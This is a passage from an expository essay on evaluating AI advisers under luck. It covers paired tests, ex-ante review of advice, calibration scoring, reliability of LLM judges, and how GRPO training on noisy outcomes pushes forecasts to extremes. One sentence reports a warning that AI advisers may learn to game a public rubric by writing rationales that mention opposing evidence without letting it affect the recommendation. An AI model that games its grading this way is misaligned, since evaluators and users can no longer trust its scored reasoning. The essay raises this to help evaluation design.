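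Poor estimates can also make the corrected results noisier than the original ones. One set, which a statistical model learned from a small sample of hands, raised the standard error from 8.8 to 9.9. When Kim and Sandholm gave less weight to hands where the model was unsure, the standard error fell to 7.5. But this weighting can introduce bias, because the uncertain hands may be ones that a player tends to win or lose. Before using a correction, an evaluator can test it on old results to see whether it reduces the variance.

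### Giving two advisers the same cases

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two advisers is better may not need to measure luck. If each farmer plants half a field on one adviser's recommendation and half on the other's, both halves get the same rain. As long as both crops respond equally to rain, it doesn't affect the difference in profit between the halves, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the average rainfall or the value of a millimetre of rain. With the figures above, this comparison needs 36% as many results for each adviser as one where the advisers have separate farmers in separate seasons. It needs only 18% as many farmers, because each farmer supplies a result for both advisers. Splitting the fields also removes differences in soil and skill between farms, which may further reduce the number of farmers needed.

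Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for testing language models. If two models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

If the two scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, using the same questions for both halves the variance of the difference between them. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same gap is better evidence of a difference in ability if both students took the same exam.

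Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant when the evaluator ignores the pairing, and by 8 points when the evaluator uses it. Also averaging several answers to each problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. AI advisers suit this kind of test because an evaluator can give a model the same case again with no memory of the first time.

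Duplicate poker deals the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped. Ganzfried gives an example in which one human has a pair of aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000. In another room, a second human has the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The first result alone favours the human, but the two together favour the computer by $5,000. The Claudico match used duplicate throughout, and its result was still only borderline statistically significant. Schmid calls the improvement from duplicate modest. The two hands count as only one measurement, and the same cards can lead to very different betting.

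Two advisers judged on the same cases can still have different luck after they give their advice. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied AI agents in a simulated office where software tools sometimes fail at random. The simulator can repeat the same failures in two runs. If the failures account for a share λ of the variance in results, an evaluator who doesn't match them needs 1 ÷ (1 − λ) times as many comparisons as one who does, or 2.5 times as many when λ is 0.6. Luck can still affect the difference that remains after matching, because an agent may recover from a failure in one run and not in another. Matching also makes it harder to estimate how often a single agent succeeds overall, since runs that share failures have a smaller effective sample size.

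Outside a simulator, an evaluator can rarely compare the results of conflicting advice on the same case. Two advisers can assess the same lawsuit, but if one recommends settling and the other recommends going to trial, the user can follow only one of them.

### Adjusting for where users started

Some users are in a better position than others before they get any advice, and this starting position can also serve as a control variate. In poker, for example, a player's seat affects their chances because it determines whether they act first or last. Burch and colleagues treated the seat as the result of a coin toss and corrected for it the same way they corrected for cards.

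For business advice, the starting position could be last year's profit. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns users to two advisers, and by chance the first adviser's users earned an average of 1,050 last year and the second's earned 1,000. If each extra unit of last year's profit is associated with 0.6 more this year, the first adviser's users should earn 30 more on average even if the advice is equally good, so the evaluator subtracts 30 from their lead. If last year's profit has a correlation of 0.7 with this year's, the adjustment roughly halves the number of users needed for the same precision. Otis and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance in their trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs.

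Random assignment matters here because it makes the difference in starting positions a matter of luck. If users choose their own adviser, the more ambitious ones may prefer the first adviser, and adjusting for last year's profit will not remove the effect of their ambition. The evaluator must also measure the starting position before the adviser gives any advice, or the adjustment may subtract some of the benefit of the advice.

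### When a correction goes wrong

A correction depends on the right average. If the climate has become drier and the true average rainfall is now 450 mm, an evaluator who still uses 500 mm will overstate the average profit by 4 × 50 = 200, however many results they collect. This error cancels out in a comparison of two advisers over the same seasons. Sometimes an evaluator can calculate the average instead of relying on old records. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses signals generated by language models as control variates in tests of mathematical reasoning, and finds the signals' averages by sampling the models repeatedly.

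The advice must also have no influence on the event. Advice can change soil moisture but not rainfall. Suppose an adviser recommends irrigation, which does as much good as 50 mm of rain. An evaluator who corrects for soil moisture would treat the extra water as good luck and subtract 200 from the adviser's result, even though the water came from following the advice.

The hardest mistake to notice is correcting for something the adviser should have foreseen. Suppose that before the dry season a reliable forecast predicted 400 mm of rain, but the adviser ignored it and recommended a variety of maize that needs a lot of water. The full correction raises the farmer's profit from 700 to 1,180, which hides the adviser's mistake. Only the 20 mm between the forecast and the actual rainfall was luck, so the evaluator should add 80, for a corrected profit of 780. The correction should use the average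 that a well-informed adviser would have expected at the time. Similarly, removing market exposure from trading results can remove the effect of skill, because an agent may have chosen that exposure skilfully.

In most fields, evaluators can measure much less of the luck than they can in poker. Suppose a court assigns judges at random in the settlement case, and users with good advice win 90% of the time before half of the judges and 70% before the other half. An evaluator who knows these rates can correct each verdict for the judge, but the correlation between judge and verdict is only 0.25, so the correction removes about 6% of the variance. The rest comes from events such as a witness changing their story, and nobody has a reliable average for those.

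## Judging advice by what was known when it was given

An evaluator who can't measure most of the luck in a result can ignore the result and rate the advice on what the adviser knew at the time. The evaluator then doesn't have to wait for the result, but the rating depends on whether the evaluator uses the right criteria, which is hard to check without results.

### The procedure

An ex-ante assessment has four steps:

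1. Freeze the record. Before anyone knows the result, save the user's question, the documents and data the adviser had, its full answer and any probabilities it gave.
2. Hide the result from the reviewers, along with anything written after the advice.
3. Score the options the adviser considered, the evidence it used, its probabilities, the fit with the user's aims and the reasoning.
4. Compare the recommended option with the best one available at the time.

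Running an AI adviser again later is no substitute for a record saved when the advice was given. The company may have replaced the model, and a model with web access may find the outcome. Even the same model can give different advice on the same information. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* tested AI advisers on university students' records. When a GPT-4o system received the same record ten times, it departed from its first recommendation in 2.9% of repeats by one of the paper's counts and 11.0% by another.

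The record should also show what the adviser could easily have looked up. A reviewer who considered only what the adviser knew would excuse it for not reading the contract, for example.

For the last step, the reviewer can calculate how much the recommendation gave up:

shortfall = EU(best available option) − EU(recommended option)

If the chance of winning is 40%, a recommendation to go to trial has a shortfall of 60,000 − 40,000 = 20,000. If the chance is 59%, the shortfall is 1,000. A reviewer who marked advice only as right or wrong would treat these two mistakes as equal.

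### Criteria from decision analysis

The criteria come from decision analysis, the field that Ward Edwards and Ronald Howard helped develop. Edwards's rule that a decision must be judged by the stakes and the odds covers probabilities and utilities, but it does not assess the list of options. Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* credits Howard with a broader standard. Its six elements, also set out in *The Requirements for Decision Quality*, are an appropriate frame (what the decision is about), creative alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and commitment to action.

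Howard's 1988 article *Decision Analysis* distinguishes how people should decide from how they actually decide. The same distinction applies to judging decisions. Most people in the replication of the surgery experiment thought that results should count, but this describes how people judge and doesn't settle which standard an evaluator should use.

Suppose the user in the settlement case sends the contract and correspondence to an AI adviser, which replies: "Reject the offer. You have about an 80% chance of winning 100,000, so a trial is worth about 80,000, against 60,000 now. The main risk is your former partner's account of the March meeting." A reviewer who has the same documents but doesn't know the verdict might assess this reply as follows.

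| Criterion | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Options | Considers accepting or refusing, but not a counter-offer |
| Evidence | Uses the contract and names the strongest evidence against the user |
| Probabilities | 80% matches the reviewer's own estimate |
| Fit with the user's aims | Never asks whether the user could afford to end up with nothing |
| Reasoning | The arithmetic is right and supports the recommendation |

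Commitment to action is missing from the table because it depends mostly on the user.

Failing to suggest a counter-offer matters little. If the other side would accept 85,000 with a probability of 30%, and the user could still go to trial after a refusal, asking for 85,000 is worth 0.3 × 85,000 + 0.7 × 80,000 = 81,500, which is 1,500 more than the recommendation is worth. Not asking about the user's finances could matter far more, because the settlement is the better choice for someone who needs 60,000 to keep a house.

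An average score would hide this. If the reviewer gives the five criteria 1, 2, 2, 0 and 2 points out of 2, the average is 1.4, which looks respectable. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* treats the elements as links in a chain, with a decision only as strong as its weakest link. That rule works better here, but it would overstate the importance of the missing counter-offer if that were the weakest link. It is better to estimate how much expected utility the user could lose because of each weakness.

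Reviewers need expertise to make such estimates, and experts are expensive and disagree. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found it impractical to get a credible list of correct choices for a set of insurance claims for these reasons. He measures instead how closely an adviser's choices follow expected utility, given beliefs and utilities that a statistical model estimates from the choices:

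P(choose option i) = exp(α × EUᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(α × EUⱼ)

When α is 0, the adviser picks at random. If a trial has an expected utility of 0.8 and a settlement 0.6, an adviser with an α of 5 recommends the trial 73% of the time, and one with an α of 20 does so 98% of the time. Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models, with the insurance claims and with gambles on urns. In two of the four combinations of model and task, he detected that α changed with the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

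This test can be done without knowing the results or consulting experts, but it covers only part of what makes advice good. An adviser that always estimates an 80% chance as 40% can be perfectly consistent and still talk its users into poor settlements.

### Hiding the result instead of ignoring it

To ignore a verdict they already know, reviewers have to work out what they would have thought without it. Fischhoff's students could not do this, and Baron and Hershey's participants let results they considered irrelevant affect their ratings. Rereading the file may not help, because reviewers who know the trial was lost keep noticing the arguments against going to trial. Specialists such as the anaesthesiologists are susceptible too, and telling LLM judges to ignore the outcome doesn't work reliably. Reviewers who never learn the verdict avoid these problems.

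Reviewers can still guess a hidden result from the way a company selects its cases. Suppose 1,000 users each go to trial with an 80% chance of winning, and the company sends reviewers all 200 losses but only 80 of the 800 wins. Of the 280 files, 71% are losses, so a reviewer who knows the policy will expect any given file to be probably a loss. The company can avoid this by choosing files at random.

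Reviewers should eventually see the result, because a court judgment may reveal a contract clause that they also missed. The company can have them submit their ratings first and then show them the result. They may change a rating only if they can point to something in the frozen record to justify it. The difference between the two ratings shows how much the reviewers' view of the advice depended on the result. The company should do this after wins as well as losses.

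### Checking the probabilities later

The reviewer's estimate of 80% could be wrong too. If the adviser gives a probability each time, an evaluator can compare these forecasts with the results once enough are known. An adviser is well calibrated if events to which it assigns an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose half of the users have an 80% chance of winning at trial and half have a 40% chance. An adviser that tells everyone they have a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of them would win. But at 60%, a trial and a settlement are worth the same, so the forecast doesn't help anyone choose between them.

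The Brier score does detect the difference. It takes the gap between each forecast and what happened, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, squares it, and averages the squares, so lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the adviser states *q*, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from luck, and the adviser can't reduce it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the adviser's own error and disappears only when *q* equals *p*. An adviser therefore gets its best average score by stating what it believes, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The average unsquared gap lacks this property. For a user with an 80% chance of winning, it would be 0.32 for an honest forecast and 0.20 for a forecast of 100%, so the adviser would score better by overstating its certainty.

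| Adviser | Forecast for users with an 80% chance | Forecast for users with a 40% chance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the cases apart | 80% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Gives everyone the average | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Tells them apart but exaggerates | 99% | 10% | 0.26 |

The exaggerating adviser has the worst score, although users who relied on its forecasts would choose correctly between going to trial and settling. An evaluator should therefore score the recommendations separately from the forecasts.

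If the first two advisers forecast the same cases, an evaluator needs about 160 verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. But users with weak cases will often settle, so the forecasts for those cases can't be checked against a verdict.

### Treatment choices in sepsis

Ratings based on what was known at the time can also show how advice affects the decisions of the people who receive it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 US critical-care physicians. The study used six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adapted from real patients. The physicians had to choose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

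The researchers set the measure of quality before they recruited participants. Five critical-care specialists, each with at least 15 years of experience, rated all 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). They did not see the AI system's output. The treatments with the highest consensus rating counted as optimal, and each patient had one to four of them. A physician's score therefore depended only on the treatment they chose.

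The AI system estimated the risk of each treatment from deaths among similar past patients. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment for these cases only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who actually saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI advice, but this difference was not statistically significant. A third group saw only a list of treatments to avoid and chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than the group that saw the recommendation.

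When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a similar treatment, for example by accepting the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs. These similar treatments were optimal far more often than those that differed more from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. An evaluator who rated only the advice, or recorded only whether physicians followed it, would have missed any such benefit.

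The specialists' consensus is still an opinion. Physicians without AI advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each patient, which suggests the right answer was far from obvious. Sivaraman and colleagues call the ratings an imperfect proxy for patient survival.

### Equal accuracy, different standards of evidence

Two groups of users can be right equally often and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two people each check 100 contracts, half of which contain an exit clause. The first person finds 35 of the 50 clauses and wrongly reports a clause in 15 of the other 50 contracts. The second finds 40 clauses and wrongly reports a clause in 20 contracts. Both are right 70 times, but the second person accepts weaker evidence that a clause exists. If a false report leads a user to walk away from a binding contract, the second person's mistakes may do much more harm.

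Signal detection theory measures this standard of evidence with a criterion *c*:

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

*H* is the share of real clauses the person finds, *F* is the share of other contracts where they wrongly report one, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. The first person's *c* is 0 and the second's is about −0.29. A lower value means the person needs less evidence to say yes.

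In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used this measure to compare ways of presenting AI help. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some received no help, and some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Others could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation.

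Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups. But the three groups with recommendations had criteria, or standards of evidence, 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without help. The group that explored the evidence on its own did not differ significantly from the group without help. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their criteria were no different.

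The lower standard did not necessarily harm anyone. Participants without help were very cautious, with a *c* of about 1.16, so those with recommendations still demanded a lot of evidence. The task was also a word puzzle with no real stakes. The experiment is a reason to check which mistakes users make after an AI recommendation, since a single accuracy score counts all mistakes together.

### Can AI models do the reviewing?

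Expert reviewers are scarce, so companies will want LLM judges to score advice before the results are known. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested whether such scores are stable enough to publish for investments, where results can take years. Four models received an hour of cryptocurrency prices, a portfolio and a set of limits, and wrote trading decisions with reasons. Three LLM judges then scored 1,000 of these from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria.

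The researchers decided beforehand to publish a ranking only if the judges' average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, reached 0.4. If it fell below 0.2, they would draw no conclusion about the models. The overall kappa was 0.72. On individual criteria, it ranged from 0.94 for whether the trading actions were coherent to 0.20 for whether the model took account of its limits.

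Vague wording may explain some of the judges' disagreement about limits. Chang and colleagues rewrote that criterion to require explicit arithmetic on cash, positions and borrowing, and had GPT-5.5 rescore 120 of the decisions. The top-scoring model changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Qwen3. Only one judge used the new wording, so nobody knows yet whether it improves agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first overall with every judge, and it stayed first when the researchers left out the judge from its own model family. The other three models were within 0.03 points of each other, and their order differed between judges. A company that used a single judge would have published an order for those three that another judge's scores would not support.

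Chang and colleagues also mixed in 100 artificial rationales. The long, confident but wrong ones averaged 1.44 points, against 4.35 for the ordinary rationales, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. But the short, correct ones averaged only 1.54, which the researchers attribute to a severe penalty for texts under about 60 tokens (words or parts of words). Length can't be the whole explanation, because 84% of Gemini's ordinary rationales were that short, compared with only 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models scored about the same. The artificial rationales may have lacked something else on the rubric's fixed list of criteria.

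Even perfect agreement would not show that the judges recognise good investments. Chang and colleagues make no such claim, and they still treat actual long-term returns as the final test.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared LLM judges with experienced researchers on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale and the researchers were confident of their scores. The best model, Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so in 77%.

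Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the scores could be due to guessing. Experts also find this difficult. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other only about 53% of the time, and the higher figure applies to the clearest cases. The test measures agreement with experts. It can't show whether the experts are right, because nobody has carried out the competing proposals to see which leads to better research. A reader commented on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

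Some models rarely reject anything. *SoundnessBench* (2026), another test with research proposals, found that the older model LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of those they considered weak. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. As with Benk and Miller's participants, the way the task was presented changed how much evidence the model required.

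Presentation also affects comparisons. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), LLM judges compared pairs of scientific hypotheses, and their choices shifted noticeably when researchers swapped the order or asked which hypothesis was worse rather than better. An evaluator can detect the effect of order by asking in both orders and treating a pair as undecided if the answer changes.

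### The objection that judges reward what sounds good

Without results, reviewers can only compare advice with their own idea of what good advice looks like. They formed that idea partly from articulate people and polished reports, so a fluent, thorough and confident answer may score well even if it misleads users. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they share the same taste. A longer rubric doesn't help either, because each criterion is another belief about what leads to good results that needs testing. The five sepsis specialists could all be wrong about when to give fluids, and their agreement wouldn't reveal it. A profession that never compared its standards with results could refine them for decades without getting better at helping people.

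The student-advice test in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* gives this objection some support. Two of the systems tested used GPT-4o to search students' records in different ways. Averaged over four points in the course, the first matched the reference decisions 56% of the time, the lowest rate of any system tested, and the second matched them 65% of the time. An LLM judge still scored the first system higher, at 0.818 against 0.743. But the judge gave its top score, 0.918, to a system that matched the reference about 95% of the time.

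Two systems made identical decisions and differed only in which model wrote the explanation, yet the judge scored them 0.849 and 0.918. This is a better sign that writing style affected the scores. The gap is almost as large as the one between the worst system and the second worst, where the judge preferred the worst.

The test is weak evidence about which system gave the best advice. The paper reports different scores in different places, and the reference decisions come from a rule the sole author wrote. The rule can use a student's final result, which no adviser could have known, and nobody has checked whether following it helps students. The author also works for a company and designed the approach that did best.

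Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, compared an LLM judge's opinions with later events. A model wrote 200 ideas for AI research, half with access to papers published before June 2023 and half without. Jiang then looked for similar papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by its most successful match, based on citations and whether a leading conference had accepted the paper. Ideas with no match scored zero.

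The judge gave the two groups nearly equal average scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Measured against later papers, the ideas written with access to the literature scored 2.5 times as high as the others. Within that group, ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower against the later papers (a correlation of −0.29), as did those it expected to have more impact (−0.22). Ideas it rated as more feasible tended to score higher (+0.25). None of these correlations was statistically significant in the other group.

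Jiang's measure favours ideas close to what other people published, so an original idea may score zero because nobody else had it. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, six months into the period treated as the future, so the model may have reproduced ideas from some of the papers it appeared to predict. The negative correlation with novelty is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that novelty is bad. The result for expected impact is more worrying, because the later score was meant to capture impact.

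### Testing the criteria on many results

The best reply to the objection is to use results to test the criteria, and then use the criteria to judge individual cases:

1. Have reviewers score hundreds of frozen records without knowing the results.
2. Once the results are in, correct them for measurable luck and check which criteria predict better ones.
3. Test the criteria that pass on new cases.
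4. Use those that pass again to rate single pieces of advice, with the result hidden.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether users are more likely to win at trial when an adviser names the strongest evidence against them. If 70% of users win when the advice did this and 60% win when it didn't, the evaluator needs about 355 verdicts in each group to detect the difference. Whether the advice named that evidence then becomes a criterion based on about 700 verdicts, over which much of the luck averages out. When a reviewer later applies the criterion to one user's advice, that user's own verdict doesn't affect the rating.

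The difference might instead arise because well-documented cases, which give the adviser more evidence to discuss, are also easier to win. The company could rule this out by having the adviser check for opposing evidence in a randomly chosen half of new cases and comparing the average sums that users in each half end up with, including those who settle.

Even a perfect criterion will predict individual results poorly. If it always distinguishes advice with an 80% chance of success from advice with a 40% chance, and both are equally common, its correlation with success is only 0.41. If the chances are 65% and 55%, the correlation is 0.10, and detecting that correlation takes about 780 cases. A low correlation may therefore be due mainly to luck in the results rather than a useless criterion, and Jiang's figure of 0.25 for feasibility could be quite good.

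The third step guards against choosing a criterion only because it happened to fit past outcomes. A worthless criterion that passes by chance, like the luckiest of 20 unskilled advisers, will probably fail on new cases.

Sivaraman and colleagues used both pooled results and expert ratings. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the physicians' actual decisions. But the advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal test results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The specialists' low ratings of the advice in the six difficult cases fit this pattern. The researchers did not check whether patients who received the higher-rated treatments survived more often, so the comparison did not directly test the specialists' criteria.

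Pooled results can't validate every criterion. No number of verdicts will show whether the adviser should have asked about the user's house. Rare disasters may not appear in the data, and a new kind of decision has no past results. Evaluators still have to rely on argument and experts in these cases.

A criterion can also stop working after it has passed a comparison with results. Chang and colleagues warn that once a rubric is public, AI systems may learn to write rationales that score well on it, and the risk is greater if developers use the scores as rewards in training. An adviser might then mention some opposing evidence in every answer without letting it affect the recommendation. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, using advice from the current system.

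## What luck does to AI advisers trained on results

Companies can also train an AI adviser on the results of its advice. In reinforcement learning, a language model answers many questions, a program gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Suppose the reward for legal advice is the sum the user ends up with, and the user can either accept a settlement of 60,000 or go to trial with a 40% chance of winning 100,000. Each time the model recommends a trial and the user wins, training makes the model more likely to repeat that poor advice. Over many users, recommending a trial brings an average reward of only 40,000, so the losses should eventually outweigh the lucky wins. How many results that takes depends on the training method, and with some methods it may never happen.

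### Forecasting a die

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a University of Oxford thesis, gives the example of a model that has to forecast the chance that a fair die will land on six. The model's reward depends on its Brier score, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if a six comes up | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
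| 1/6 (correct) | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The correct forecast has the best average score but never the best score on a single roll. A forecast of 0% beats it five times in six, and a forecast of 100% beats it when a six comes up. Training on a single roll that came up six would favour the 100% forecast, which has the worst average score in the table.

### Many answers to one question

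Many developers train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. This works well in mathematics, where a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. But when a model forecasts a die roll, the program scores all its answers against the same roll.

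Suppose the model answers 20% and 30%. The first is closer to 1/6, and it gets the better score if no six comes up (0.04 against 0.09). If a six comes up, the second gets the better score (0.49 against 0.64), and training moves the model in the wrong direction. A thousand answers about the same roll would have the same problem, because a six favors high forecasts over low ones. Rain on a split field, by contrast, helps both crops equally.

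Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) write in *Future-as-Label* that comparing answers within a group "reduces variance from outcome noise". The 20% forecast's score has a standard deviation of 0.22 across rolls, and subtracting the group average cuts this to 0.04. But that forecast beats the group average by only 0.008 on average, so it takes about 20 rolls for its average lead to be as large as the typical error in that average.

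### Why GRPO can make a model overconfident

Dividing by the standard deviation does more lasting damage because it introduces an error that more results can't remove. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of winning a lawsuit and the model gives two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.03 after a win and worse by 0.17 after a loss. With only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores were.

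| Lead of the 90% forecast | User wins (80% of cases) | User loses (20% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dividing | +0.03 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| After dividing | +2 | −2 | +1.2 |

Before the division, the accurate forecast is better on average. After it, the exaggerated forecast is, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out what happens in larger groups. The true advantage of a forecast *q*, when the event has probability *p*, is

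A(q) = p × [r(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p) × [r(q, 0) − μ₀]

Here *r(q, 1)* is the forecast's reward if the event happens and *r(q, 0)* its reward if it doesn't, while μ₁ and μ₀ are the average rewards of the model's forecasts in each case. If GRPO only subtracts the group average, its estimate for a group of *G* answers averages (*G* − 1) ÷ *G* times the true advantage. Luck then makes the estimate noisy without favouring any forecast. With the division, the average becomes approximately

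p × [r(q, 1) − μ₁] ÷ σ₁ + (1 − p) × [r(q, 0) − μ₀] ÷ σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards in the two cases. Once most of the forecasts are above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence when the event doesn't happen. In the lawsuit example, the division shrinks the penalty after a loss nearly six times as much as the gain after a win.

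Bereket and Leskovec then simulated 20 kinds of question, each with its own true probability. Standard GRPO ended up forecasting 1%, the lowest value allowed, for every kind with a probability below 50%, and 99%, the highest, for every kind above 50%. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies, was 24 percentage points. Without the division, it was 0.2 points. When they trained a language model to predict the results of real gene experiments, the error was 29 points with the division and 4 without it.

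Both versions were on the correct side of 50% about equally often, so an evaluator who checked only that would have missed the problem. But a user with a 55% chance of winning who was told 99% would turn down a settlement of 60,000 for a trial worth 55,000 on average.

Forecasts of real events show the same pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% when the researchers left out the division. The modified version sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, which the researchers reduced by adding penalties.

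### Learning arithmetic from coin flips

To measure how much luck slows learning, Levy trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems with known answers between 25 and 75. One version of the model learned from the exact answers. For another, a random draw replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100 and otherwise became 0. The best reply was still 40, but the training data never contained that number. A third version was rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

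After 512 problems, the version with exact answers got about 75% right and the format-only version about 67.5%. The version trained on coin flips averaged about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Luck in the flips mattered a great deal. Of two early runs that differed only in the flips, one finished closer to the exact-answer result and the other closer to the format-only result.

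Levy concludes that the coin flips usually did harm. They were clearly much worse than exact answers, by four standard deviations, but the gap between them and no answers at all was only one standard deviation, so they may have taught the model nothing rather than harmed it.

Small errors are especially hard to learn from single results. If the true probability is *p* and another forecast is wrong by *d*, the correct forecast's Brier score is better by only *d*² on average, while luck typically moves the difference by 2*d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) on each result. The average lead is therefore as large as its typical error only after about

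results = 4p(1 − p) ÷ d²

When the right answer is 40, it takes about 384 coin flips to tell it from 45 in this sense, but only 24 to tell it from 60. With 512 different problems, a model has few chances to correct an arithmetic error of a few points.

In October 2026, Levy added a note to the thesis that keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation in the experiments "weakens the outcome-based results". The division pushes answers towards 0 and 100, and every correct answer lay between 25 and 75, so some of the poor performance may be due to the method rather than luck. The division is less likely to explain why other models in the thesis, trained on real forecasting questions with known outcomes, ended up answering 50% to everything, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes.

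### Training on 5,120 real events

Turtel and colleagues had much better results in 2026. They used news articles to generate questions about events between July 2024 and early 2025, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 of those questions. The model saw only articles from before each forecast date. It wrote four forecasts per event, and its reward for each was the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened, which is also a proper scoring rule. The researchers subtracted the group's average reward from each forecast's reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

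On 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and cut the calibration error from 21.8 to 10.4 percentage points. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which makes tools for generating such training data, but they have released the model and the data.

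These results are compatible with Levy's. Levy compared training on coin flips with training on exact probabilities, while Turtel and colleagues compared training on outcomes with no further training. A model can learn something from outcomes even if it would learn much more from true probabilities, which nobody knows for most real events. Turtel and colleagues also used ten times as many questions, a larger model and a version of GRPO without the bias towards extreme forecasts.

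The models also had to learn different things. The 32-billion-parameter model started with a Brier score close to the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, and its average calibration error was about 22 percentage points. An error that large adds at least 0.218², or about 0.05, to a Brier score. A habit such as overconfidence affects many questions, so results from unrelated events can help correct it. In arithmetic, a coin flip for one problem gives a model little information about how to solve the next.

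Another way to reduce the effect of luck is to train on a market's estimate of the probability instead of the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends market estimates for events with few similar cases, such as presidential elections, and outcomes for events with many. For example, if the true chance is 80% and the market's estimate is always 85%, the error stays at 5 points however many similar events the model trains on. The average of *n* outcomes has a typical error of 40 ÷ √*n* points, which falls below 5 only after 64 similar events, so the market's estimate is the better training target until then.

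In a thesis, Levy trained models on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions, and even the smallest model's predictions ended up closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Levy scored the models against market prices rather than outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show which would have forecast the events better.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead

A developer can also reward reasoning without waiting for the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, did this to train DeepForecaster, a forecasting agent with 35 billion parameters. They first checked by hand the reasoning behind 150 forecasts by leading AI agents on 30 Polymarket questions, looking for errors such as overstating the evidence or changing a probability without good reason. The agents picked the correct outcome about as often when their reasoning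 contained such errors as when it didn't.

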